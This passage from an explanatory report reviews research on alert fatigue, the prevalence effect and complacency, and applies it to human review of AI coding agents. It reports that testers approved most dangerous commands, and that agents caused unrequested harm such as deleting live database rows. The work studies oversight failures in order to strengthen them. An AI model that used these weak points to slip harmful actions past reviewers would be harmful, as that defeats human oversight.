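|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it worse | More alerts than the reviewer has time for | Alerts that arrive together or during demanding work | More past exposures to the same alert |
| After a break from alerts | Recovery, if no backlog has built up | Recovery, until alerts interrupt again | Partial recovery |
| When the alert looks different | No change | No change | Stronger response |
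| When a new alert comes into use | Weak response from the start | Weak response from the start | Strong response that then declines |

Changing the alert's appearance is the most informative of these tests because it doesn't change the reviewer's time or workload. Giving the reviewer a break is less informative because we would expect at least some recovery under all three mechanisms.

### Security warnings that people stop looking at

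The clearest evidence of habituation comes from research on computer security warnings. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) repeatedly showed people the same images while scanning their brains. Activity in the visual areas fell sharply with repetition, both for security warnings and for images of ordinary software, but it fell more steeply for the warnings. The researchers concluded that people who tune out warnings aren't necessarily lazy or careless.

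*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that attention to a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it and fell further after that. People habituated much less to a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance each time, both in the brain scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

To test whether attention recovers overnight, the group repeated the test over a five-day working week, combining brain scans with eye tracking (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, 2017). Attention partly recovered between days, when people saw no warnings, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings*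 (2018). The polymorphic warning kept its advantage for all five days, with only four variations in its appearance. Habituation predicts both results, while a shortage of time would not explain why a new appearance helped.

A weaker response in the brain's visual areas doesn't prove that people missed a warning. They may need less time to take in a warning they recognise, just as a driver doesn't read every letter on a stop sign. This quick recognition causes harm when a message looks familiar but its content has changed. To find out whether decisions suffer, researchers have to measure what people do.

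*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment that compared standard permission warnings with polymorphic ones, whose appearance changes. People heeded the standard warnings much less often as the weeks passed. The decline was much slower with polymorphic warnings, and people still heeded most of them after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), from the researchers' university, gives the benefit of changing the appearance as 20%, which could mean 20 percentage points or a relative increase of a fifth. Either would be a worthwhile gain from a cosmetic change.

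### Declining responses at low volumes

Doctors' responses to an alert can decline even when the alert is rare. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks. Their record software alerted them when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial, so that they could refer the patient. The doctors received 907 alerts in all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, or about five each, one every seven weeks.

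Doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at the start and about 35% at the end. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks. This has to be a relative fall, which would bring the rate down to about 31% after eighteen such periods, because a fall of 2.7 percentage points each time would bring it almost to zero.

The doctors received this alert only once every seven weeks, so it probably didn't overload them by itself, although they may have received many other alerts too. They may have become habituated to it, or the alerts may have become less relevant to them. Health Data Management's *Study* reports that referrals fell from about 33% to 9%, a much faster drop than in responses. Doctors may have referred their most suitable patients early on, or learned that few of their patients qualified, and then had less reason to answer. Response rates also fell further among community doctors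 than among those at universities. Different levels of interest in the trial might explain that gap, but repetition alone wouldn't.

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, found that recall was worse when people received more messages, at similarly low rates. They sent health workers in the Seattle area a public health message every few months and telephoned five to ten days later to ask what it was about. Some of the workers also received other messages from the local health department. Each additional message a week was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling the study message. If 60% of workers would otherwise have recalled it, about 47% would with one more message a week.

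One more message a week takes only a few minutes to read, so lack of time can't explain much of this. The interviews tested memory, and people may have read every message and then mixed them up. Such confusion would matter less to a reviewer who decides on each alert as it arrives than to one who has to connect today's alert with last week's.

The researchers randomly assigned people to email, fax or text message, but they did not control how many other messages people received. That number depended largely on whether people had joined the health department's mailing lists, and only 24% of participants had. The researchers also suggest that recall improved later because people were recovering from the large number of messages sent during the 2009 flu pandemic. Recall rose from 24% of interviewees for one study message to 42% for the next, but the two messages had different topics, and the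 second may have been more memorable.

### More reminders per visit, fewer accepted

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested whether overload or habituation better explained alert fatigue in ordinary medical practice. They analysed the records of 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed them 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about 20% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

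The researchers' overload hypothesis was that a shortage of time and mental load together would make clinicians less likely to accept alerts when they had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. Their habituation hypothesis, which they called desensitisation, was that clinicians would accept a new reminder less often as time passed after its launch.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with sicker patients seemed to accept fewer reminders, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

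The 30% fall in acceptance may reflect a limit on how many actions fit into a visit rather than a loss of attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, which at an acceptance rate of 20% is about 0.64 accepted reminders. With one more reminder and an acceptance rate of 14%, the figure is about 0.59. On this rough estimate, clinicians accepted nearly as many reminders per visit whether they saw three or four. This fits overload well. Any harm to patients depends on whether clinicians chose the most important reminders, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

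*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alert that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after it. Staff clicked the alert's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so clicks per alert fell from about 60% to 14%. A hospital that tracked only clicks per alert would conclude that its staff were paying less attention. The new format may have offset some harm from the extra alerts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume.

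In Ancker's study, total workload, measured by patients or visits per year, had no detectable effect on the share of reminders clinicians accepted. This is weak evidence against an effect of time pressure, because a part-time clinician can have few visits in a year and still be rushed on working days. The result does suggest that the number of alerts at each decision matters more than the yearly total.

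A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite supports this and comes closer to measuring mistakes. Expert reviewers examined cases where staff had overridden warnings about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

### What the clinicians' averages can't show

Ancker and colleagues compared averages for clinicians, not individual visits. A doctor whose patients trigger four reminders per visit differs in many other ways from one whose patients trigger three. To show that volume itself lowers acceptance, they would have needed to compare visits with more and fewer reminders for the same doctor. Clinicians also differed for reasons unrelated to volume. For instance, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, although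 both accepted fewer than 1% of them.

The link between repeated reminders and declining them may exist partly because declining causes repeats. The software will probably show a declined reminder again at a later visit, so clinicians who decline more reminders will see more repeats and more reminders per visit. Clinicians declined 88% of the later reminders in a series when they had declined the first, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many of those who declined probably had a lasting reason, such as a patient who refuses vaccines, in which case the repeats were irrelevant as well as numerous.

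The results for drug warnings fit a simple account of overload less well. For each additional drug warning per visit, clinicians were 91% more likely to accept a given reminder, and each additional reminder was associated with a 49% higher chance of accepting a drug warning. If all alerts drew on one limited supply of attention, both associations should have been negative.

Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains the link between drug warnings and accepted reminders. People who take many medicines trigger more drug warnings and may also need more of the recommended care, so their doctors have better reason to accept reminders. The link appeared only after adjustment for other factors, which is another reason for caution. But if differences between patients can produce a large positive association, they could also have produced part of the negative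 one. Clinicians accepted drug warnings so rarely that the data are compatible with more warnings making acceptance of them either much less or much more likely.

### Six new reminders

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders introduced during the study. Each ran for at least six months and reached at least ten clinicians five or more times. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The researchers think it dropped because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then fell slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

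This seems to conflict with the experiments on security warnings, but the two kinds of study covered very different timescales. In the experiments, much of the decline came at the second exposure. Ancker and colleagues calculated acceptance by month, so the first month's average would have hidden a decline over the first few exposures.

The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and a new reminder presumably looked much like the old ones. If habituation spreads between similar alerts, they may have been habituated to a new reminder before they first saw it. The flat lines show that acceptance did not keep falling month after month, but the clinicians may still not have considered each reminder afresh.

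### Slower responses to bedside alarms

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were not actionable.

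The researchers then measured how long nurses took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. The times below are in minutes.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
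|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold from the lowest group to the highest, although the highest group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest after 80 or more alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. Nurses answered 90% of alarms within 25 minutes after a quiet two hours, but took more than an hour to answer the same share after the noisiest periods.

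Almost no ward alarms were actionable, so the actionable share can't have differed much between the three groups. The cry-wolf effect could still have contributed, because a nurse who has answered 80 useless alarms has more reason to expect the next to be useless than a nurse who has answered ten. Habituation would also predict slower responses. The researchers call their results consistent with alarm fatigue but don't claim to have identified a mechanism.

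The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for other differences, some of which could explain the whole pattern. A nurse whose patient's monitor sounds often may have a sicker patient and more to do. A nurse who has just found a loose sensor also has a good reason not to hurry back when the same monitor sounds again. The count covered only one patient's alarms, while ward nurses typically looked after two to four patients, so it didn't measure the total number of alarms each nurse faced.

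Response time to all potentially critical alarms is also only a proxy for response time to actionable ones. A later video study recorded 11,745 alarms over 551 hours, of which 50 were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. With so few actionable alarms, researchers can hardly measure whether nurses are slow to answer them. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses who have had to rescue a patient answer that patient's later alarms faster, but such rescues were also too rare to test this.

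### Studies that found no effect of volume

Some research has found no link between the number of alerts and how often doctors override them. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, who compared studies of drug warnings and found no evidence that doctors override a larger share where there are more alerts. Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Bryant and colleagues, who found no correlation. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bryant's study covered two university hospitals, where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts. The override rate did not differ significantly between the hospitals.

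When doctors override 93% of alerts, the override rate has little room to rise, so even a large effect of alert volume would be hard to detect. Hospitals also differ in ways other than volume. One with sicker patients will have more alerts, and a larger share of them may warrant action, which lowers the override rate while the extra volume raises it.

Suppose doctors at one hospital get 10 alerts a day, 10% of which deserve action, and they act on 80% of those. Doctors at a second hospital get 40 alerts a day, 20% of which deserve action, and they act on only 40% of those. If doctors at both hospitals override every irrelevant alert, the override rate is 92% at each. Comparing override rates would show no effect of volume, even though doctors miss 20% of the alerts that matter at the first hospital and 60% at the second.

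Following one hospital over time removes some of these differences. Légat and colleagues cite two such studies of allergy warnings, and the override rate rose in both. In one, it rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. In the other, it rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006, while the number of alerts in the sample grew from 105 to 420. But allergy lists and warning rules can change a lot over five or ten years, so the later alerts may also have been less relevant.

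*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) rates the evidence for alert fatigue as strong because observational and qualitative studies agree. That seems fair if alert fatigue means that doctors override most alerts. The evidence is less convincing that alert volume is the cause, because in observational studies, settings with more alerts usually also differ in workload and in how relevant the alerts are.

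A study from Seoul, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to isolating the effect of alert volume because it tracked how each doctor's behaviour changed. It analysed 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors in the first 18 months of a new record system. The alerts appeared beneath the prescription as the doctor typed and didn't block any work, so interruption is unlikely to explain the results. Doctors overrode 62% of the alerts. The override rate began to climb after about a year, and on average it was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. After adjustment for specialty and seniority, it rose about three percentage points more among the doctors who received the most alerts than among those who received the fewest.

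The timing of the rise in overrides doesn't fit habituation, which should have weakened responses in the first weeks and then levelled off. The system began producing alerts at a higher rate at about the same time, so doctors may have been reacting to the extra volume, or the additional alerts may have been less useful. Cha and colleagues didn't assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so we can't tell which from their data.

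## What happens when real problems are rare

Reviewers can miss the one important alert even when their queue is short enough to give them plenty of time. They may have been watching for too long, stopped expecting to find anything, or come to trust the monitor so much that they no longer look. Each of these can happen without the others.

A vigilance decrement can occur even when problems are common. Suppose a reviewer reads raw agent logs for four hours, without a monitor, and one log in five contains a real problem. If she catches 90% of the problems in the first hour and 70% in the last, neither rarity nor trust can explain the decline. The prevalence effect can occur without hours of reviewing. A reviewer who has seen only one harmful action in the past month may approve the next one, even if it is the first alert of the day. *Complacency*, in the narrower sense that researchers use,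 means checking a system too little because it has been reliable. A developer whose monitor has been right for months may stop looking at the actions it leaves unflagged. If an update then breaks the monitor, harmful actions could become common and the developer would still miss them, even when fully rested.

### Time on watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his two-hour laboratory task, detection declined most clearly after 30 minutes. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that later researchers found the decline could begin within five minutes, depending on the demands of the task.

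Why it happens is still an open problem after more than 75 years of work, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. Some theories say that monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* explains, and others that it is so dull that the mind drifts.

Detection rates can fall for several reasons. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a statistical model to separate them, based on how 99 young adults responded to stronger and weaker signals at the start and end of a session. If people only want more evidence before they respond, the curve that relates signal strength to detection shifts sideways. If they have become worse at telling signals from noise, the curve gets shallower. If their attention lapses at times, they sometimes miss even the strongest signals,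 and the top of the curve drops. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes.

In many vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, whereas an approval prompt stays until someone answers it, so the vigilance decrement may be smaller for prompts than for live monitoring. But *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites evidence that the decrement occurs even when people can go back and correct their answers, so haste is not its only cause.

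Cutting the number of alerts should help only if it also cuts the time reviewers spend watching for them. A reviewer with 34 alerts can work through them in one sitting and stop, but one who has to stay at the screen all day in case an alert appears watches for just as long as before, with less to do.

### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence on rarity comes from experiments in which people search for objects in cluttered pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a bit like an X-ray of a suitcase. People could look for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

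Wolfe and his co-authors suspected that people who keep answering "no tool" speed up until they give up too soon to find one. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff proposed in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often see the tool, but only after pressing the key for "absent". They had 20 people search 1,400 pictures each, and let half of the people press another key to reverse their previous answer.

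| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, after corrections | False alarms, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

People who had an extra key for correcting their answers initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but they recognized nearly two-thirds of those mistakes as soon as they made them. A developer who clicks "allow" out of habit may also notice the mistake immediately, but by then the command has probably run.

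Slips of this kind explain less when the search is harder. With X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. In 2007 the group also tried seven ways of reducing the effect, which included forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one of them helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people after each picture whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also gave more false alarms. (Planted test cases, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines, rest on a similar idea.)

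### Do people see less, or demand more evidence?

For the people who couldn't correct their answers, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion give a $d'$ of about 3.7 whether 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures contained a tool, and a $c$ that rose from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4 as tools became rarer. People could still tell tools from other objects equally well, but they needed more evidence before they would answer "present". These figures are rough, because the ten people made only about six false alarms in total when tools were rarest. Cautious judgement and habitual key presses would also look the same in this calculation, since both produce more "absent" answers.

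A stricter criterion can be quite sensible. If a share $p$ of items are real problems, and $C_M$ and $C_F$ are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}\right]$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 2% should raise the criterion by about 1.05. The searchers raised theirs by about 0.8, somewhat less than a perfect decision-maker who cared only about accuracy would. But Fleck and Mitroff had asked them to treat the task like airport security and stressed that they must not miss a tool. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, its severity exactly offsets its rarity, and the best criterion at 2% is the same as it would be at 50% with equally bad mistakes. People seem to adjust to how rare problems are without adjusting enough to how bad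 a miss would be.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how readily they report a target, moved towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they distinguish targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was no smaller among professionals than among novices. Its size is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and because the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

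People may both change their criterion and give up early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each picture before they answer. But the criterion can also shift without any rush. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags held a target. People gave more false alarms than usual but did not answer "present" any faster. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early quitting as the cause.

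*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a different explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when there is little to find. If that is right, the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may partly share a cause, though they would still have different triggers.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether an effect found mostly in students also occurs in radiologists at a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in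 a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, where half of the cases had cancer. In that session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in all 15.

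Evans and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that one set of readings took place during real work and the other in a laboratory. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the difference between the two settings. But the radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which puts their sensitivity at roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If that gap is real, rarity probably wasn't the only problem in the clinic, because rarity usually shifts only the criterion. Interruptions or time pressure could have contributed. With only 50 cancers, the gap could also be due to chance.

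An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. This conflicts with the clinic's result less than it seems to, because the study measured how well readers separated sick from healthy cases, and that measure is meant to be independent of their criterion for calling a case sick. A 2008 reanalysis by the same group found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

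*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that airport screeners miss rare targets too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners spotted them better. The improvement carried over into the fifth set, where weapons were rare again.

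How rare each *kind* of problem is also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

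The same could happen in a queue with plenty of true alerts. In the strict queue from the earlier example, 14 of about 34 alerts are for harmful actions. If 13 of those are careless deletions and one is a leaked access token, the reviewer gets plenty of practice at spotting deletions but hardly any at spotting leaks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an extreme case. Wolfe's group put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans, and only four of the 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules reported it.

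### Attacks hidden in ordinary email

Reviewers of AI agents mostly read text and commands, not pictures, so the email task in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is closer to their work. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, so each halving of their share lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

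The evidence is thin, however. According to the security company Kaspersky, the sample was 33 students. Each student in the 1% group received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks rests on 33 emails. Since every participant handled the same number of emails, rarer attacks also meant fewer attacks per session, so it is hard to say whether the share of attacks or their number mattered.

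Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automatic filters make people worse at catching whatever still gets through. A filter can still reduce the number of successful attacks. For example, if people miss 10% of attacks when 60 emails in 300 are attacks, and 30% when a filter has cut the number to three, then six attacks succeed without the filter and an average of 0.9 succeed with it. But anyone who measured the 10% miss rate in a test full of attacks and applied it to the filtered emails would predict only 0.3 successes, a third of the true figure. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a batch where half of the agent's actions are harmful could overestimate their catch rate in the same way.

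### Trust in a reliable monitor

Unlike the prevalence effect, which changes how people judge an item in front of them, complacency changes whether they look at it at all. A reviewer can be careful with every alert but complacent about everything the monitor leaves unflagged, in which case improving the alert queue won't help.

The standard demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which people flew a simple simulator and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored a set of gauges for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and rose and fell for others. Those with the constant system noticed far fewer of the faults it missed. When watching the gauges was their only job, people noticed most of those faults. As in the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, having other tasks made a large difference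 to how much people checked.

To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to work out how much checking the risk justifies and then show that people do less. Evidence that they leave actions unchecked isn't enough. With the lenient monitor in the earlier example, about one unflagged action in 5,000 is harmful, so a developer who reads none of them may be making good use of their time. A missed problem doesn't prove complacency either, because even a sensible amount of checking will miss some.

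The effects of trust and rarity are also hard to separate in everyday oversight, because a monitor that earns trust by working reliably also fails rarely. The 1993 experiment helps separate them because its two groups differed in how steady the system was. A reviewer who misses a monitor's first failure in a year might have trusted it too much, or might have glanced at the evidence without expecting a failure.

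### When people start to see more problems

Most of these results suggest that people report fewer of the problems in front of them as problems become rarer. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They showed people a long series of dots in shades between purple and blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to harmless ones. The researchers used the term *prevalence-induced concept change* for this tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. In signal detection terms, people's criterion becomes looser, whereas the prevalence effect would make it stricter.

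The tasks are hard for different reasons. Tools are easy to recognize but hard to find in the clutter. Levari's dots appeared one at a time, so participants only had to decide which ones counted as blue. A broader definition of "tool" wouldn't help someone who stopped searching before looking at the right part of the picture.

Feedback seems to matter more. Wolfe's early participants learned after each picture whether they had been right, while Levari's did not. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lyu, Levari and others that varied feedback in a categorisation task. People widened the rare category when they got no feedback and became stricter about it when they did. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" begin to doubt their standard unless feedback keeps confirming that "no" was correct.

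Cox (2026) found a similar reversal in visual search, reported in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. People looked for a letter T among Ls, and either 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who received no feedback did not miss more, but they gave more false alarms. This is a conference abstract, and 20% is not very rare by the standards of airports or hospitals.

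Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed three times as many tools when tools were rare. However, a message on the screen told them whether tools would be common or rare in the next set. People may miss more problems because they know problems are rare, and feedback is only one way they learn this. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) offers some support for this. When feedback in a mammogram task exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, they became too ready to report cancer even though it was rare.

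Removing feedback also seems to weaken the prevalence effect more often than reverse it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each item added about one standard deviation to the shift in criterion. Since the average shift was 1.8, people in the studies without feedback must still have moved towards "absent" on average. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, people without feedback showed no reliable shift in either direction.

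When a developer blocks a harmless command from an AI agent, the task stalls and the mistake is obvious within seconds, but approving a harmful command may look correct for weeks before anyone notices the problem. Developers also know from experience that most of the commands they are asked to approve are harmless. The delayed feedback and this experience would both make them more prone to the prevalence effect, in which people miss problems more often because the problems are rare.

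Concept change seems more likely among people who grade flagged logs for severity, because severity has no sharp boundary and they may never learn whether their grades were right. As agents improve, these reviewers might start marking problems as serious that they would once have called minor. The number of serious problems they report could then hold steady while the real number falls, and a company that tracked only their reports would see no improvement.

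## Evidence from people supervising AI agents

Research on alarms, luggage screening and drug prescribing can only suggest how people will review an AI agent's actions. In 2026, several groups began to measure this directly. They found that developers approve nearly every prompt, and that most people approve a clearly dangerous command when it appears among ordinary ones. It is less clear that the number of prompts causes this. In another study, people saw only a dozen prompts, half of them unsafe, and still approved more than half of the unsafe ones.

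### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.)

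The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

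A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, but the testers rarely did so. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester for each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain the decline, and so would the prevalence effect, because a tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has learned that dangerous ones are rare. Limited knowledge of shell commands wouldn't explain it, though it may have kept some testers from recognising the danger. Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether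 the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

The company tested its own product shortly before making it the default, so the result deserves more caution than one from an independent group. The classifier's 89% is roughly consistent with the 83% it caught in Anthropic's earlier set of 52 real dangerous actions. The human figure is harder to interpret. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if an agent deleted something, and they were less able than the code's owner to tell whether a command was out of place. It may even be reasonable to assume that nothing valuable is at risk in a test environment. But people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them.

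The published results also leave out how often testers blocked harmless prompts. Without that rate, we can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or criterion, so we can't tell whether they read the commands and wanted stronger evidence of danger, or didn't read them at all. It seems more likely that they didn't read the commands that were clearly dangerous.

The experiment is good evidence that people in long sessions approve prompts without examining them, but much weaker evidence of how often developers would let an agent wipe their own database. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

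### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users are paying attention. If one prompt in 200 deserved refusal, a user who refused exactly those would approve 99.5% of prompts, more than the observed 97%.

An earlier Anthropic post gave the approval rate as 93%. The company may have counted different prompts for the two figures, but if the figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject has more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agents may have become better at staying within the task.

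Users are much more critical of plans. In Claude Code, an agent can describe what it intends to do and wait for approval before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans. It is tempting to conclude that people pay attention when they have fewer decisions to make. Plans do arrive less often than commands, but they also differ from commands in several other ways:

- A plan is in ordinary language, while a command may be a dense line of code that the developer would need minutes to decipher.
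- A plan covers many later actions, so each decision matters more.
- A plan arrives before any work has started, when a change of direction costs little, whereas refusing a command interrupts a task.
- A plan can be safe but still not what the developer wants. The share of plans that deserve a "no" is probably far higher than the share of commands that do.

Rejecting a plan is often a normal step in agreeing on one. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent's choices and refined the plan over several rounds. They put effort into this stage partly to have less to review and repair later. The 39% shows that users engage with plans, but not that they would examine commands as closely if they received fewer of them.

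Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

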